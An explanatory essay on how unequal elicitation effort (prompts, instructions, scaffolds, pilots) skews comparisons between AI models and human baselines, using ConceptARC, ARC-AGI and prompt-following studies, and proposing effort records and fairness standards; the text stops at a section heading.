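# Unequal elicitation effort in comparisons of AI models and people

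## What elicitation effort is and how it comes to differ

Claims that an AI model is better or worse than people at some task usually rest on a test that researchers gave to both. Elicitation is everything researchers do to get a test-taker, human or model, to show what it can do on the task, including writing instructions, choosing examples, setting the answer format and deciding what help to allow. Elicitation effort is the work they put into explaining, illustrating, clarifying and tuning the task for one side of the comparison. Researchers often put more effort into one side than the other, and part of the gap between the two scores may then come from that difference.

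Take ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside or top and bottom. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and one new grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, gave the puzzles to people they had recruited and paid online. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, later gave them to several AI models and compared the results with those people's answers. A model received:

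- written instructions, lightly adapted from those of an earlier public competition on similar puzzles
- the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour (in other runs, as images)
- a required answer format, a machine-readable text object (JSON) holding the rule and the finished grid
- in some runs, permission to write and run Python code

A participant received:

- the grids as pictures
- an on-screen editor for drawing the answer grid
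- a request to state the rule as well
- up to three guesses, of which Beger and colleagues counted only the first

OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did slightly better than people or far worse on the same puzzles, depending on whether it received the grids as digits or as images. It solved 77.1% from digits, while people, who saw images, solved 73%. From images, o3 solved 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could also run Python.

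A prompt is the text a model receives with a task, including instructions, context and examples. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot test adds a small number of them. A scaffold is software around the model that plans its steps, feeds back results or has it check its work. A scaffold can greatly improve a model's score on one task and make no difference on another. In tests for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a scaffold and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the same scaffold.

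A human baseline is the score of a group of people on the test a model takes, used as a reference point. Baselines are calculated in different ways. The 73% above is an average over online participants. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation ranks the people who completed a level by how few moves they needed and uses the upper-median person. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, the baseline is the best attempt among at least two experts per task.

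### Performance, competence and auxiliary task demands

A score is imperfect evidence of an ability. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because they panic.

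One common cause of the second kind of failure is an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with subject-verb agreement in English. Suppose the question is whether a language model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". An evaluator can ask: show the model both sentences, numbered, and tell it to answer 1 or 2 according to which is better English. Or the evaluator can skip the question and look at the probabilities. A language model of the usual kind works by assigning a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, so one can feed it each sentence separately and add up the logarithms:

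log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | all earlier words)

The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. Passing the first version also takes skills separate from knowledge of grammatical agreement, because the model must understand the question, compare two sentences as objects and answer with a numeral.

The sentence pair comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, in which Hu and Levy (2023) ran both kinds of test on six models. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking the model, or better. They concluded that a model's failure when asked does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that the performance gap between demanding and undemanding versions of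 a test is widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. They compare this with young children, who may fail a task because they misunderstood the question or could not hold all of it in memory.

Removing an auxiliary demand is different from making a test easier. In Hu and Frank's example of an arithmetic test, using larger numbers makes the arithmetic harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a reading task without changing the arithmetic.

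More capable models still sometimes fail to meet such demands. Beger and colleagues marked a grid wrong if it was in the wrong format, for instance with brackets around the rows. When they rescored the answers to accept other formats, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as the people's score. Rescoring changed nothing for o3 in the setting where it scored 77.1%. The participants filled in cells in an editor, so they were unlikely to make this kind of formatting error.

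The same study includes a case where performance exceeded competence. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a stated rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people, though the team could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. Some of the models' rules relied on the numerical order of the digits that stood for colours, a shortcut people could not have used because they never saw the digits. The digit format therefore spared the models a perceptual task they did poorly, but it also gave them unintended clues.

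### Why the effort differs

Elicitation effort differs mostly because trying new instructions is easier and cheaper with a model than with people. On a short test, the evaluator can edit a few lines of the prompt and run the items again, because the model keeps no memory of the earlier run. People remember the items, so someone who has worked through them under one version of the instructions is of little use for testing the next, and every rewording needs new participants.

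Recruiting and testing those participants takes money and time. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), an earlier puzzle set in the same series, participants earned $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. The organisers recorded 515 sessions with 407 people, so they paid at least $59,000 before bonuses. Online studies are cheaper. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues paid 117 people $15 an hour. They also needed consent forms and an ethics board's approval, and changing the procedure can require the board to approve the study again.

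ConceptARC illustrates how elicitation effort can come to differ. In the original study, GPT-4 got a plain text prompt. Later the same year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) tested GPT-4 again with a much fuller prompt that included instructions and a solved example. In 2025, Beger and colleagues tested newer models with another prompt and access to Python, but reused the human answers from the original study. However, they deliberately kept their prompts close to the competition's, and they note that other prompts might elicit better performance.

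The cost argument weakens when the test is long. Running one frontier model through all of *ARC-AGI-3* can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the foundation did much of its revising in response to tests with people. It brought them into a test centre three days a week, and ten people tried each game. If fewer than two finished a game, it went back to its developer, with video replays to help find where players had got stuck. People and models got similarly sparse instructions, with no explanation of the rules, and the models played under one fixed prompt of five sentences. But the games had been revised until people could follow them. This suits the foundation's purpose of finding things that are easy for people and hard for models. It also means that people can solve every game in the set partly because the foundation removed or reworked the ones they could not.

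Incentives also affect elicitation effort, because a developer gains from a high score for its model, while nobody's product depends on the human score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks. A company may instead prefer a low score when it is testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and McCaslin and colleagues mention the practice of reporting results only from models with their safeguards switched on.

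Psychologists' habits can favor the human participants. They usually give people a tutorial, some practice and feedback, because an experiment on confused participants is worthless, but they do not always do the same for a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over nested grammar in which the experimenters had trained the people but tested the models zero-shot. Millière and Rathkopf see a wider pattern behind this. Psychologists studying people use the distinction between performance and competence to discount both good and bad scores, but researchers studying models use it almost exclusively to discount good ones.

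The bias can therefore favour either side, and sometimes only a second experiment shows which. An earlier study had found that models were worse than people at understanding short, convoluted statements about who kissed or avoided whom. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and the question on one page and scored 85.2%. The other half could not look back at the statement once the question appeared, and they scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81%, which is between the two groups.

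Goldberg and colleagues consider the second condition the more natural test of comprehension and conclude that the original design overstated people's comprehension. This is disputable, because a model still has the statement in its prompt when it reaches the question, so the one-page version seems the closer match. The experiment does show that page layout alone made a 12-point difference, enough to reverse the ranking.

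Two studies from autumn 2026 openly report putting little elicitation effort into the AI side in one case and a lot into the human side in the other. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors and human tutors prepared students for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school, and the students made equivalent gains. The researchers gave the AI tutors little scaffolding and did little to adjust their prompts. They expect that more of either would improve the tutoring, so the result is best read as a lower bound on how well AI tutors can do. For *TasteVal*, the researchers paid each of 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before seeing the full task, which is far more preparation than most human baselines get. It is unclear whether this gave the experts an advantage, since the models' training data presumably included much of the same literature.

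### The effort record

Most published comparisons are harder to interpret than these. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They found that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly.

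An effort record is a simple remedy for the part of this that concerns preparation. It lists, for each side, the drafts, pilots, examples, clarifications and hours spent before the test. Three more terms help in filling it in. Development items are questions for writing and revising prompts or instructions, which researchers keep apart from the test. Test items count towards the reported score, and nobody uses them for tuning. A clarification is information that answers a test-taker's question or corrects a misunderstanding of the task. Here is a record for an invented study in which a model and 60 paid participants answer 200 reading questions:

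| Before the test | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the instructions | 14 | 2 |
| Pilots | 14 runs on 40 development items | 1 session, 8 people, 10 development items |
| Worked examples | 3 | 1 |
| Clarifications | 2, both about the answer format | None |
| Researchers' hours | 35 | 6 |
| Test-taker's own preparation | None | 5 minutes of practice |

The hours in the two columns cannot be compared directly. Thirty-five hours of prompt writing may have gained the model ten points or nothing, and six hours may be plenty for a task that people understand immediately. A reader can use the record to find places where unequal effort may have affected the results. The clarifications row is the most suspicious here. The researchers twice noticed that the model had misread the answer format and corrected the problem, but with only eight people in the pilot, they may never have learned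 whether participants misread anything. Somebody judging a published study can fill in the same table from the paper, leaving blank whatever it does not report.

Evaluators can follow existing examples when reporting how much effort went into eliciting a model's performance. The sample wording in McCaslin and colleagues, written for an imaginary model, lists six full-time researchers working for eight weeks and another 160 hours from outside specialists. Their checklist also includes an item on how the evaluators elicited human performance.

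It helps to print the instructions for people and models side by side, as *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) does in its comparison of people with ChatGPT. But elicitation can still differ when the instructions match. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, people and models got the same instructions except for the response format, with people clicking a button and models having to write JSON. The researchers also added dummy questions to the human tasks to catch anyone who had stopped paying attention.

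## Deciding what should be equal

What an evaluator should make equal depends on what they want to claim afterwards. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, a philosophical paper on bias in comparisons of people and machines, points out that researchers make these comparisons for very different purposes, such as explaining how the human mind works or finding out whether a machine could replace human labour. A study that is fair for one purpose can be useless for the other. Four standards cover most cases:

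| What the evaluator equalises | The claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Information about the task | Given the same facts, the model does better (or worse) than these people |
| Effort spent on preparation | With similar preparation, the model does better |
| How close each side gets to its best | The model can do better than people can |
| How closely each side's conditions match real use | The model would do this job better than the people who do it now |

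One puzzle from ConceptARC can illustrate all four. In each example pair, the first grid has several coloured shapes, and the second has the top and bottom shapes removed. The solver has to remove the right shapes from a new grid.

### The same information

Under this standard, evaluators give both sides the same information about the task. Readers can check this fairly easily by comparing the two sets of instructions. The standard rules out the crudest kind of unfairness, which is giving a hint to only one side.

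ARC Prize says in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it met this standard. It gave people and models the same "system prompt" and a list of the available moves, and told neither that this was an ARC Prize test. In the models' prompt, ARC Prize tells them that they are playing a game and should try to win, how to submit a move, and that their reply will carry over to the next turn.

Even when the instructions match, people and models can have different information during play. People remember what happened a few moves ago, while a model has only what the surrounding software passes on. According to the website Noqta, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup in 2026, and OpenAI objected that the setup discarded the model's reasoning. The dispute was over the difference between that score and 38.3%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two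 scaffolds. One carries forward notes that the model chose to keep, and the other preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. Both give the model the same facts about the game but differ in how much of its own work it can reuse.

The problem with the shapes puzzle is the format, because the digits in the text version can give a model a false clue that people never see. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and delete the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Showing the model the picture would remove the clue, but Beger and colleagues found that models often misjudge the size of a grid in an image. When o3 worked from images and could run Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%. So a model can lose under this standard because it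 misreads the image, even if it reasons well. Nobody has tested people on the text version.

### Fitting the test to the test-taker

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that identical conditions can make a test unfair. The argument comes from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air. They know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one sign language instead. He learned some words but no grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their capacity for language.

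Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such constraints "species-fair" and describes three ways to make them, each with an experiment on image recognition.

Researchers can make a comparison more equal by giving the machine some of a person's limits. Tiny changes to a photo, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. But when researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, they had to change the photo in ways that made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance. The earlier mistakes had looked like evidence that machines see in a completely different way.

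Researchers can make a comparison more equal by giving people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which people would never do unprompted. But the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose among labels from that list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance.

*Each side should get its own version of the task.* People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photo, but below a certain patch size their accuracy falls sharply. Machines' accuracy also fell sharply when one team selected the patches by testing machines. In another team's earlier experiment it had seemed to decline gradually, but that team had selected the patches by testing people.

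These experiments used image classifiers from the 2010s. Current models can answer in free text, but the reasoning still applies. For the shapes puzzle, it would support giving digits to the model and pictures to people, as long as someone checks whether either format reveals part of the answer.

An evaluator who keeps making allowances risks hiding a real difference, but Firestone argues that some differences remain even after allowances are made. Classifiers of that time could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. People and networks had the same two possible answers, the pictures were simple, and poor eyesight could not explain the result, so Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep for that type of network.

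A badly chosen test can also hide what people can do. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied garbled recordings that a speech-recognition program accepts as valid commands. These recordings are made by removing features of the sound that the program does not use. In an earlier study, listeners had to write down what they heard and none could, so the researchers called the recordings unintelligible to people. Lepori and Firestone made new recordings with the same method and recruited 100 people for each of five experiments. Every question had two options, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

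| What listeners had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pick the clip with speech in it, when the other was the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contained speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, but seeing the options only after the clip had ended | 67.8% |
| Solve a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

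People evidently understood some of what they had been unable to write down. The sums are the best evidence, because mishearing one word usually makes the answer wrong. But scoring 65% on a two-option test is far easier than transcribing a command. The missing-word experiment also used the 20 phrases, out of 54, that earlier listeners had classified most accurately, so its score is probably too high for the full set. The program never took the two-option tests, so the experiments correct a claim about people but don't support a new ranking of people and machines. That would require giving both the same kind of test.

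### The same effort

An evaluator can instead try to put equal work into both sides. If the prompt for the shapes puzzle goes through ten drafts, the participants' instructions do too, with new participants for each draft. This counters the habit of polishing the prompt but writing the human instructions only once.

Equal effort can produce very unequal results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores that people obtained by adding their own scaffolds to models. On the 25 public games of *ARC-AGI-3*, one scaffold scored 5.2% in a run that cost $2,912, and another scored 100% for $2,986. Most of the scores are self-reported, and the entries may use different models, but running cost is clearly a poor guide to the result. More work can even make results worse. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won a prize for its *ARC-AGI-3* agent in 2026, found that hand-crafted tools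 reduced the agent's performance.

The foundation keeps these results off its official leaderboard and warns against reading them as progress towards general intelligence. It argues that a custom scaffold partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. To demonstrate this, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For official scores, it wants models that nobody has specially prepared, which it likens to a person walking into the test centre for the first time. This sets elicitation effort close to zero for both models and people, apart from the earlier revision of the games to suit people.

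It is also hard to say when preparation starts. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM's team prepared the chess computer Deep Blue for the openings it expected from Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study the computer's earlier games. None of the special preparation came up in the 1997 match.

Earlier learning is hard to equalise because it is unclear how to count it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played over 100 million games against itself, while Buckner estimates that its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. But Buckner also argues that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which common sense counts as one learning example, might fairly count as tens of thousands, because the child sees the toy from many angles and the brain replays the experience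 later. An evaluator can realistically equalise only the work done for the test itself. If the model then wins, it either benefited more from that amount of work or was better to begin with, but the result does not show what either side could do with more.

### The best result on each side

If the claim is about what people and models can do, the evaluator should try to get the best out of both. This makes the result less dependent on one badly worded draft. The evaluator must then decide what "best" means, and the human results vary greatly with that choice.

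LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public puzzles of ARC, the original set on which ConceptARC is based. Before starting, participants had to solve a practice puzzle and pass a quiz on the instructions. On the harder 400 puzzles:

- people solved 47.8% on average at the first attempt
- they solved 64.2% within three attempts
- at least one of the roughly ten people who tried a puzzle solved it in 98.8% of cases

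LeGris and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $10 for five puzzles, plus a possible $1 bonus. They say that their averages describe what these workers typically do at that rate of pay, and are not a universal estimate of human ability. Higher pay for correct answers, different participants or more time pressure might have changed the result. LeGris and colleagues prefer the 98.8% figure as an estimate of what people can do in principle.

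The 98.8% figure pools the results of about ten people with three guesses each. No individual achieved it, so comparing it with a single run of a model would be unequal. The same caution applies to the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of *ARC-AGI-3*. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

Model scores depend just as much on how hard the evaluators try. *H-ARC* reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a minimal prompt, solved about 21% of a sample of the harder puzzles in two attempts. GPT-4o solved 42%, but it had worked examples, images as well as text, and thousands of candidate programs to choose from. People solved 60.2% in two attempts. The two model scores cannot show which model was better at the puzzles, because almost everything about their preparation differed.

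Beger and colleagues reused a familiar prompt, which made their results easier to compare with an earlier ARC Prize evaluation of o3, but a different prompt might have produced a higher score. They also lacked the resources to test o3's highest reasoning setting, so the model might be able to score higher than 77.1%.

There is no natural stopping point. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a preview version of o3 reached 87.5% on another set of ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. The workers in *H-ARC* earned about $2 per puzzle. For $5,000, an evaluator could have hired a team of people to check each other's answers. Tools raise the same problem. Canaan and colleagues describe the absurd end point, a "human versus AI" match in which the human may use any aid and the same program chooses the moves for both sides.

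The evaluator has to fix the time, tools and budget, and look for the best result the model and the people can each achieve within them. For the shapes puzzle, that could mean testing several prompts on development items and keeping the best, training people on other puzzles, and paying them for accuracy. If the model wins, it has beaten well-prepared people under those limits. An ordinary user who writes a prompt hastily may get much worse results from the same model.

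### The conditions of real use

Suppose a publisher of puzzle books is deciding whether its staff or a model should check new puzzles for mistakes. The staff have seen hundreds of puzzles like the one with the shapes and work from printed pages. The model would get the publisher's files and a prompt that an editor wrote in an afternoon. The information and effort are both unequal, and making them equal would give the publisher a worse answer. Cost matters too, because a model that costs $5,000 per puzzle is no use to the publisher, however well it scores.

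Canaan and colleagues discuss a case where this standard conflicts with the others. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides. The developers then made it move a camera around as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the two players. Critics also complained that it could control many units at once with inhuman efficiency. One commentator replied that the research is meant to help with real-world problems, where a program should exploit its advantages. Researchers should remove the extra speed and vision if they want to compare strategic judgement, but not if they want to put the program to work.

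Results under this standard go out of date as soon as the publisher changes its model, prompt or staff, and they may not hold for another publisher. They also reveal little about ability, since the staff might lose because they were bored by the fortieth puzzle. The standard doesn't help with most research on abstract puzzles, because hardly anyone has to solve them at work.

### Objections

A safety evaluator may want to put maximum effort into eliciting the model's best performance and very little into eliciting people's. This is right if the question is whether the model can do something dangerous at all, and no human baseline is necessary. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has published guidelines on how to elicit them. Human scores are needed when the evaluator uses them as a threshold, such as "as good as a trained biologist". Too little effort on the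 model can then make a dangerous model look safe, while too little effort on the biologists sets the threshold too low and may trigger unnecessary precautions. The first mistake is usually worse, which justifies the unequal effort, but the resulting scores don't justify a headline saying that the model outperforms biologists.

Another objection is that people bring a lifetime of context to a test, so a model needs a longer prompt just to be on equal terms. Canaan and colleagues mention that people playing a video game already know that coins are worth collecting and that cracked walls are likely to break. Test designers can reduce the need for such knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, excludes letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Where context matters, the prompt should supply it, even if the model's instructions end up longer than the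 participants'. A reasonable check is whether a sentence in the prompt would also help the participants. If it would, they should get it too.

But models can also have context that the prompt doesn't give them. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on *ARC-AGI-2*, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A human participant who had never seen such a puzzle would start with less information, even with identical instructions.

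Canaan and colleagues go further, arguing that no completely fair contest exists. They list seven respects in which the sides can differ: inputs, outputs, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. Only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human would match on all of them. This is a good argument against inferring human-level intelligence from a game, which is the claim they are attacking, but narrower claims don't require the sides to match in every respect. For example, AlphaGo had a human assistant to place its stones, and Canaan and colleagues themselves doubt that a robot arm would have made the match fairer. They also think unequal contests are worth holding, because researchers usually reduce the machine's advantages afterwards.

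The evaluator therefore has to equalise, or at least measure, the differences that could change the answer to their question. In a study of whether o3 grasps the idea behind the shapes puzzle, the digits matter a great deal, while the difference in energy source between o3 and people hardly matters.

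## Explaining the task to people and models

Instructions are among the easiest differences to control, because the evaluator writes both sets. The work has five steps:

1. Write one specification of the task, covering the goal, the labels or answers, the edge cases and the scoring.
2. Derive the participants' instructions and the model's prompt from it.
3. Pilot both texts on development items.
4. Check that the people and the model have understood the task.
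5. Log every difference between the two texts.

The specification is for the evaluator, and test-takers don't have to see it. Without one, evaluators tend to write instructions for people, explain the rest in a tutorial, and then paste only the instructions into the model's prompt. If they start from the prompt instead, human participants get a text full of advice about output formats.

### A terse instruction rewritten

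In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and models label texts from 14 political science studies. One task was to find passages in United Nations speeches that present climate change as a security threat. The first codebook (the rules for choosing a label) had a one-line rule for Yes: "Climate described as security, conflict, instability, or UNSC [UN Security Council] issue". Its entry for borderline cases was "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction", with no indication of whether to label them Yes or No.

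Suppose a speaker from a Pacific island warns that the sea may soon cover whole countries, but mentions neither war nor the Security Council. Two careful readers could easily disagree about that passage. The researchers later wrote a much fuller codebook that deals with such cases. A specification based on it could look like this:

- *Goal:* find the passages in which the speaker presents climate change as a security threat.
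- *Labels:* Yes if the speaker calls it a security problem, compares it directly to war or terrorism, or describes it as a threat to survival that needs urgent action. Otherwise No.
- *Edge cases:* war and climate change as separate subjects, No. Rising seas as one kind of damage among others, No. Rising seas that threaten a country's existence, with a call for urgent action, Yes.
- *Scoring:* one point for each answer that matches the majority of three trained coders, and no penalty for a wrong answer.

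The scoring rule is invented, as are the practical details in the participants' instructions:

> You will read 40 short passages from speeches at the United Nations. For each one, decide whether the speaker presents climate change as a security threat. Choose Yes if the speaker calls climate change a security problem, compares it directly to war or terrorism, or describes it as a threat to people's survival that needs urgent action. The speaker doesn't have to use the word "security". Choose No if the speaker only describes damage, such as floods or lost crops, or if the speaker discusses war and climate change as separate subjects. If you are unsure, choose the answer you think is more likely. You earn 5 cents for each correct answer and lose nothing for a wrong one.

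The model's prompt can use the two middle paragraphs unchanged. The log would then list what differs elsewhere:

| | People | Model | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 40 in one sitting | One per session | People may tire, or improve with practice |
| Rules | On screen beside every passage | In every prompt | None expected |
| Answer | Two buttons | An extra sentence asking for "Yes" or "No" only | Only the model can give an invalid answer |
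| Reward | 5 cents per correct answer | None | People may try harder |

The second row is easy to get wrong. If the rules appear only on the first page, people have to work from memory while the model gets the full text every time.

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) published a small log of this kind. They tested models on irony, metaphor and other indirect uses of language, with multiple-choice questions from an experiment on people. Their prompts kept the instructions given to people almost word for word, but added markers such as "Scenario:" and "Answer:" and replaced a request to answer as quickly as possible with a list of the valid option numbers. The log lets readers see that hurrying may have lowered people's scores, while the models were under no such pressure.

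Rewriting the instructions can also change what the test measures. A coder using the first climate codebook could reasonably have answered No for the island speech, but the fuller codebook requires Yes if the speaker also calls for urgent action. Scores from before and after the change therefore measure slightly different concepts. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into one category can raise agreement while making the measurement worse.

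Even the fuller codebook arguably contradicts itself. One of its examples of a Yes is a speech that lists climate change, refugees, war and violence as challenges needing urgent action. But coders are supposed to answer No when the security words refer to a separate issue, as "war" arguably does in that list. A pilot is a fairly easy way to find problems like this, which are hard for an author to notice.

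### Pilots and comprehension checks

Models can help with the first round of piloting, even for the instructions given to people. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models on a sample of texts and examining the texts on which the models disagree. In their data, people tended to disagree about the same texts. For two of the 14 studies, they also recruited five specialists with doctorates in the subject. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% where the models agreed least. An evaluator can therefore find many of the ambiguities before paying any participants.

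This is not a substitute for a pilot with human participants. Participants may stumble over a word that every model understands, overlook a paragraph or misread the screen. Small models may also disagree simply because they are bad at the task.

Accuracy in a pilot is a poor measure of comprehension, because people can give right answers for the wrong reasons. A better check uses items on which the likely misreadings lead to wrong answers. For the climate task, one item could be a speech that condemns terrorism and later praises a climate treaty. The answer is No, but someone looking only for security words will answer Yes. Another could be the island speech with a call for urgent action, which someone who insists on the word "security" will get wrong. Both people and models should receive these items.

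Comprehension checks before the test can teach the task, so people and models should get them at the same point. Checks after the test avoid this problem but come too late to help anyone who misunderstood.

### Identical wording

The simplest rule is to give people and models the same instructions. This works only if both interpret them as the evaluator intended, and evaluators can be as wrong about people as about models. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick reported that several language models did about equally well on a reading task whether the instructions described that task, described a different one or were irrelevant. They took this as evidence that models don't use instructions as people do, but they had assumed how people would respond without testing it.

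Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested the assumption. The underlying task was to read a passage and decide whether a second sentence follows from it, which researchers call natural language inference. The team combined 22 instructions with pairs of texts to make 194 items:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Instructions | Items |
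|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | 5 | 60 |
| Misleading | "Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news?" | 10 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 5 | 60 |
| Empty | Only the passage and the sentence | 2 | 24 |

The team chose the misleading items so that the stated question and the inference question had opposite answers, so a person's answer shows which question they were answering. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The person has to say whether the passage has many words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". It does, so the answer is Yes. But the sentence doesn't follow from the passage, so anyone who treats the item as an inference problem will answer No.

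The researchers collected 597 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 93 people who answered all five questions in about half a minute or less, which left 504. Only the first question counted as the test, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. The other four were controls. Two checked whether the person could do one of the tasks in the misleading instructions, and two checked whether they could do inference.

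People did well with the instructive prompts and mostly obeyed the misleading ones. When asked whether the passage and the sentence had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0% on inference. The models T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference with the same prompt, which means they ignored it. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but its behaviour varied a lot between prompts.

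When the instructions were irrelevant, such as a complaint about Middle English inflections placed between the passage and the sentence, people still scored 79% on inference, and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. This contradicts Webson and Pavlick, who had treated good performance under irrelevant instructions as unlike human behaviour. People presumably saw a passage, a sentence with a question mark and two buttons, and guessed what the researchers wanted.

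An evaluator who saw that 79% in a pilot could easily mistake it for evidence that the instructions were clear, even though they contained no information about the task.

The controls helped rule out poor inference skills as the reason people scored badly on inference under misleading instructions. Of the 504 participants, 384 got both inference controls right, and their results were much the same as the full group's. But the 238 people who got the other two controls right followed misleading instructions even more strictly than the full group. Webson and colleagues therefore excluded nobody from the main results for failing a control, since doing so could have selected people who take instructions literally. Any evaluator who excludes participants after a comprehension check runs the same risk, and should report the scores with and without them.

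The items were identical for people and models, but the surrounding text differed. Workers were told that they would earn 10 cents for each correct answer and might qualify for a better-paid study if they did well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told only that they would get a short paragraph with a yes-no question and must answer "Yes" or "No". The money may have encouraged people to look for a sensible question when the instruction made no sense. One instructive prompt also gave the options as "Yes, no or unclear", though people could choose only Yes or No.

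All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how current models treat misleading instructions. The result about people should hold for longer. However, it comes from one task, and judging whether a sentence is true may be an unusually natural response to instructions that make no sense.

Identical wording can also give a model less information than people get, because people learn part of the task from the screen. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), 211 students used a ten-point scale to answer questions about the tone and meaning of sentences such as "This food is gas". The models first got the same instructions as the students. A second prompt, given only to the models, told them to stay on the scale and justify each rating in one sentence. Their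 ratings then generally matched the students' more closely.

The students had the scale in front of them, so reminding the models of it arguably made the comparison more equal. The request for a justification is harder to defend on those grounds. Bollepally and colleagues made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped. The reminder was also badly worded, because it forbade any number "other than [1, 10]", which a literal reader could take to mean that only 1 and 10 were allowed.

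### Two text-labelling studies from the GPT-4 era

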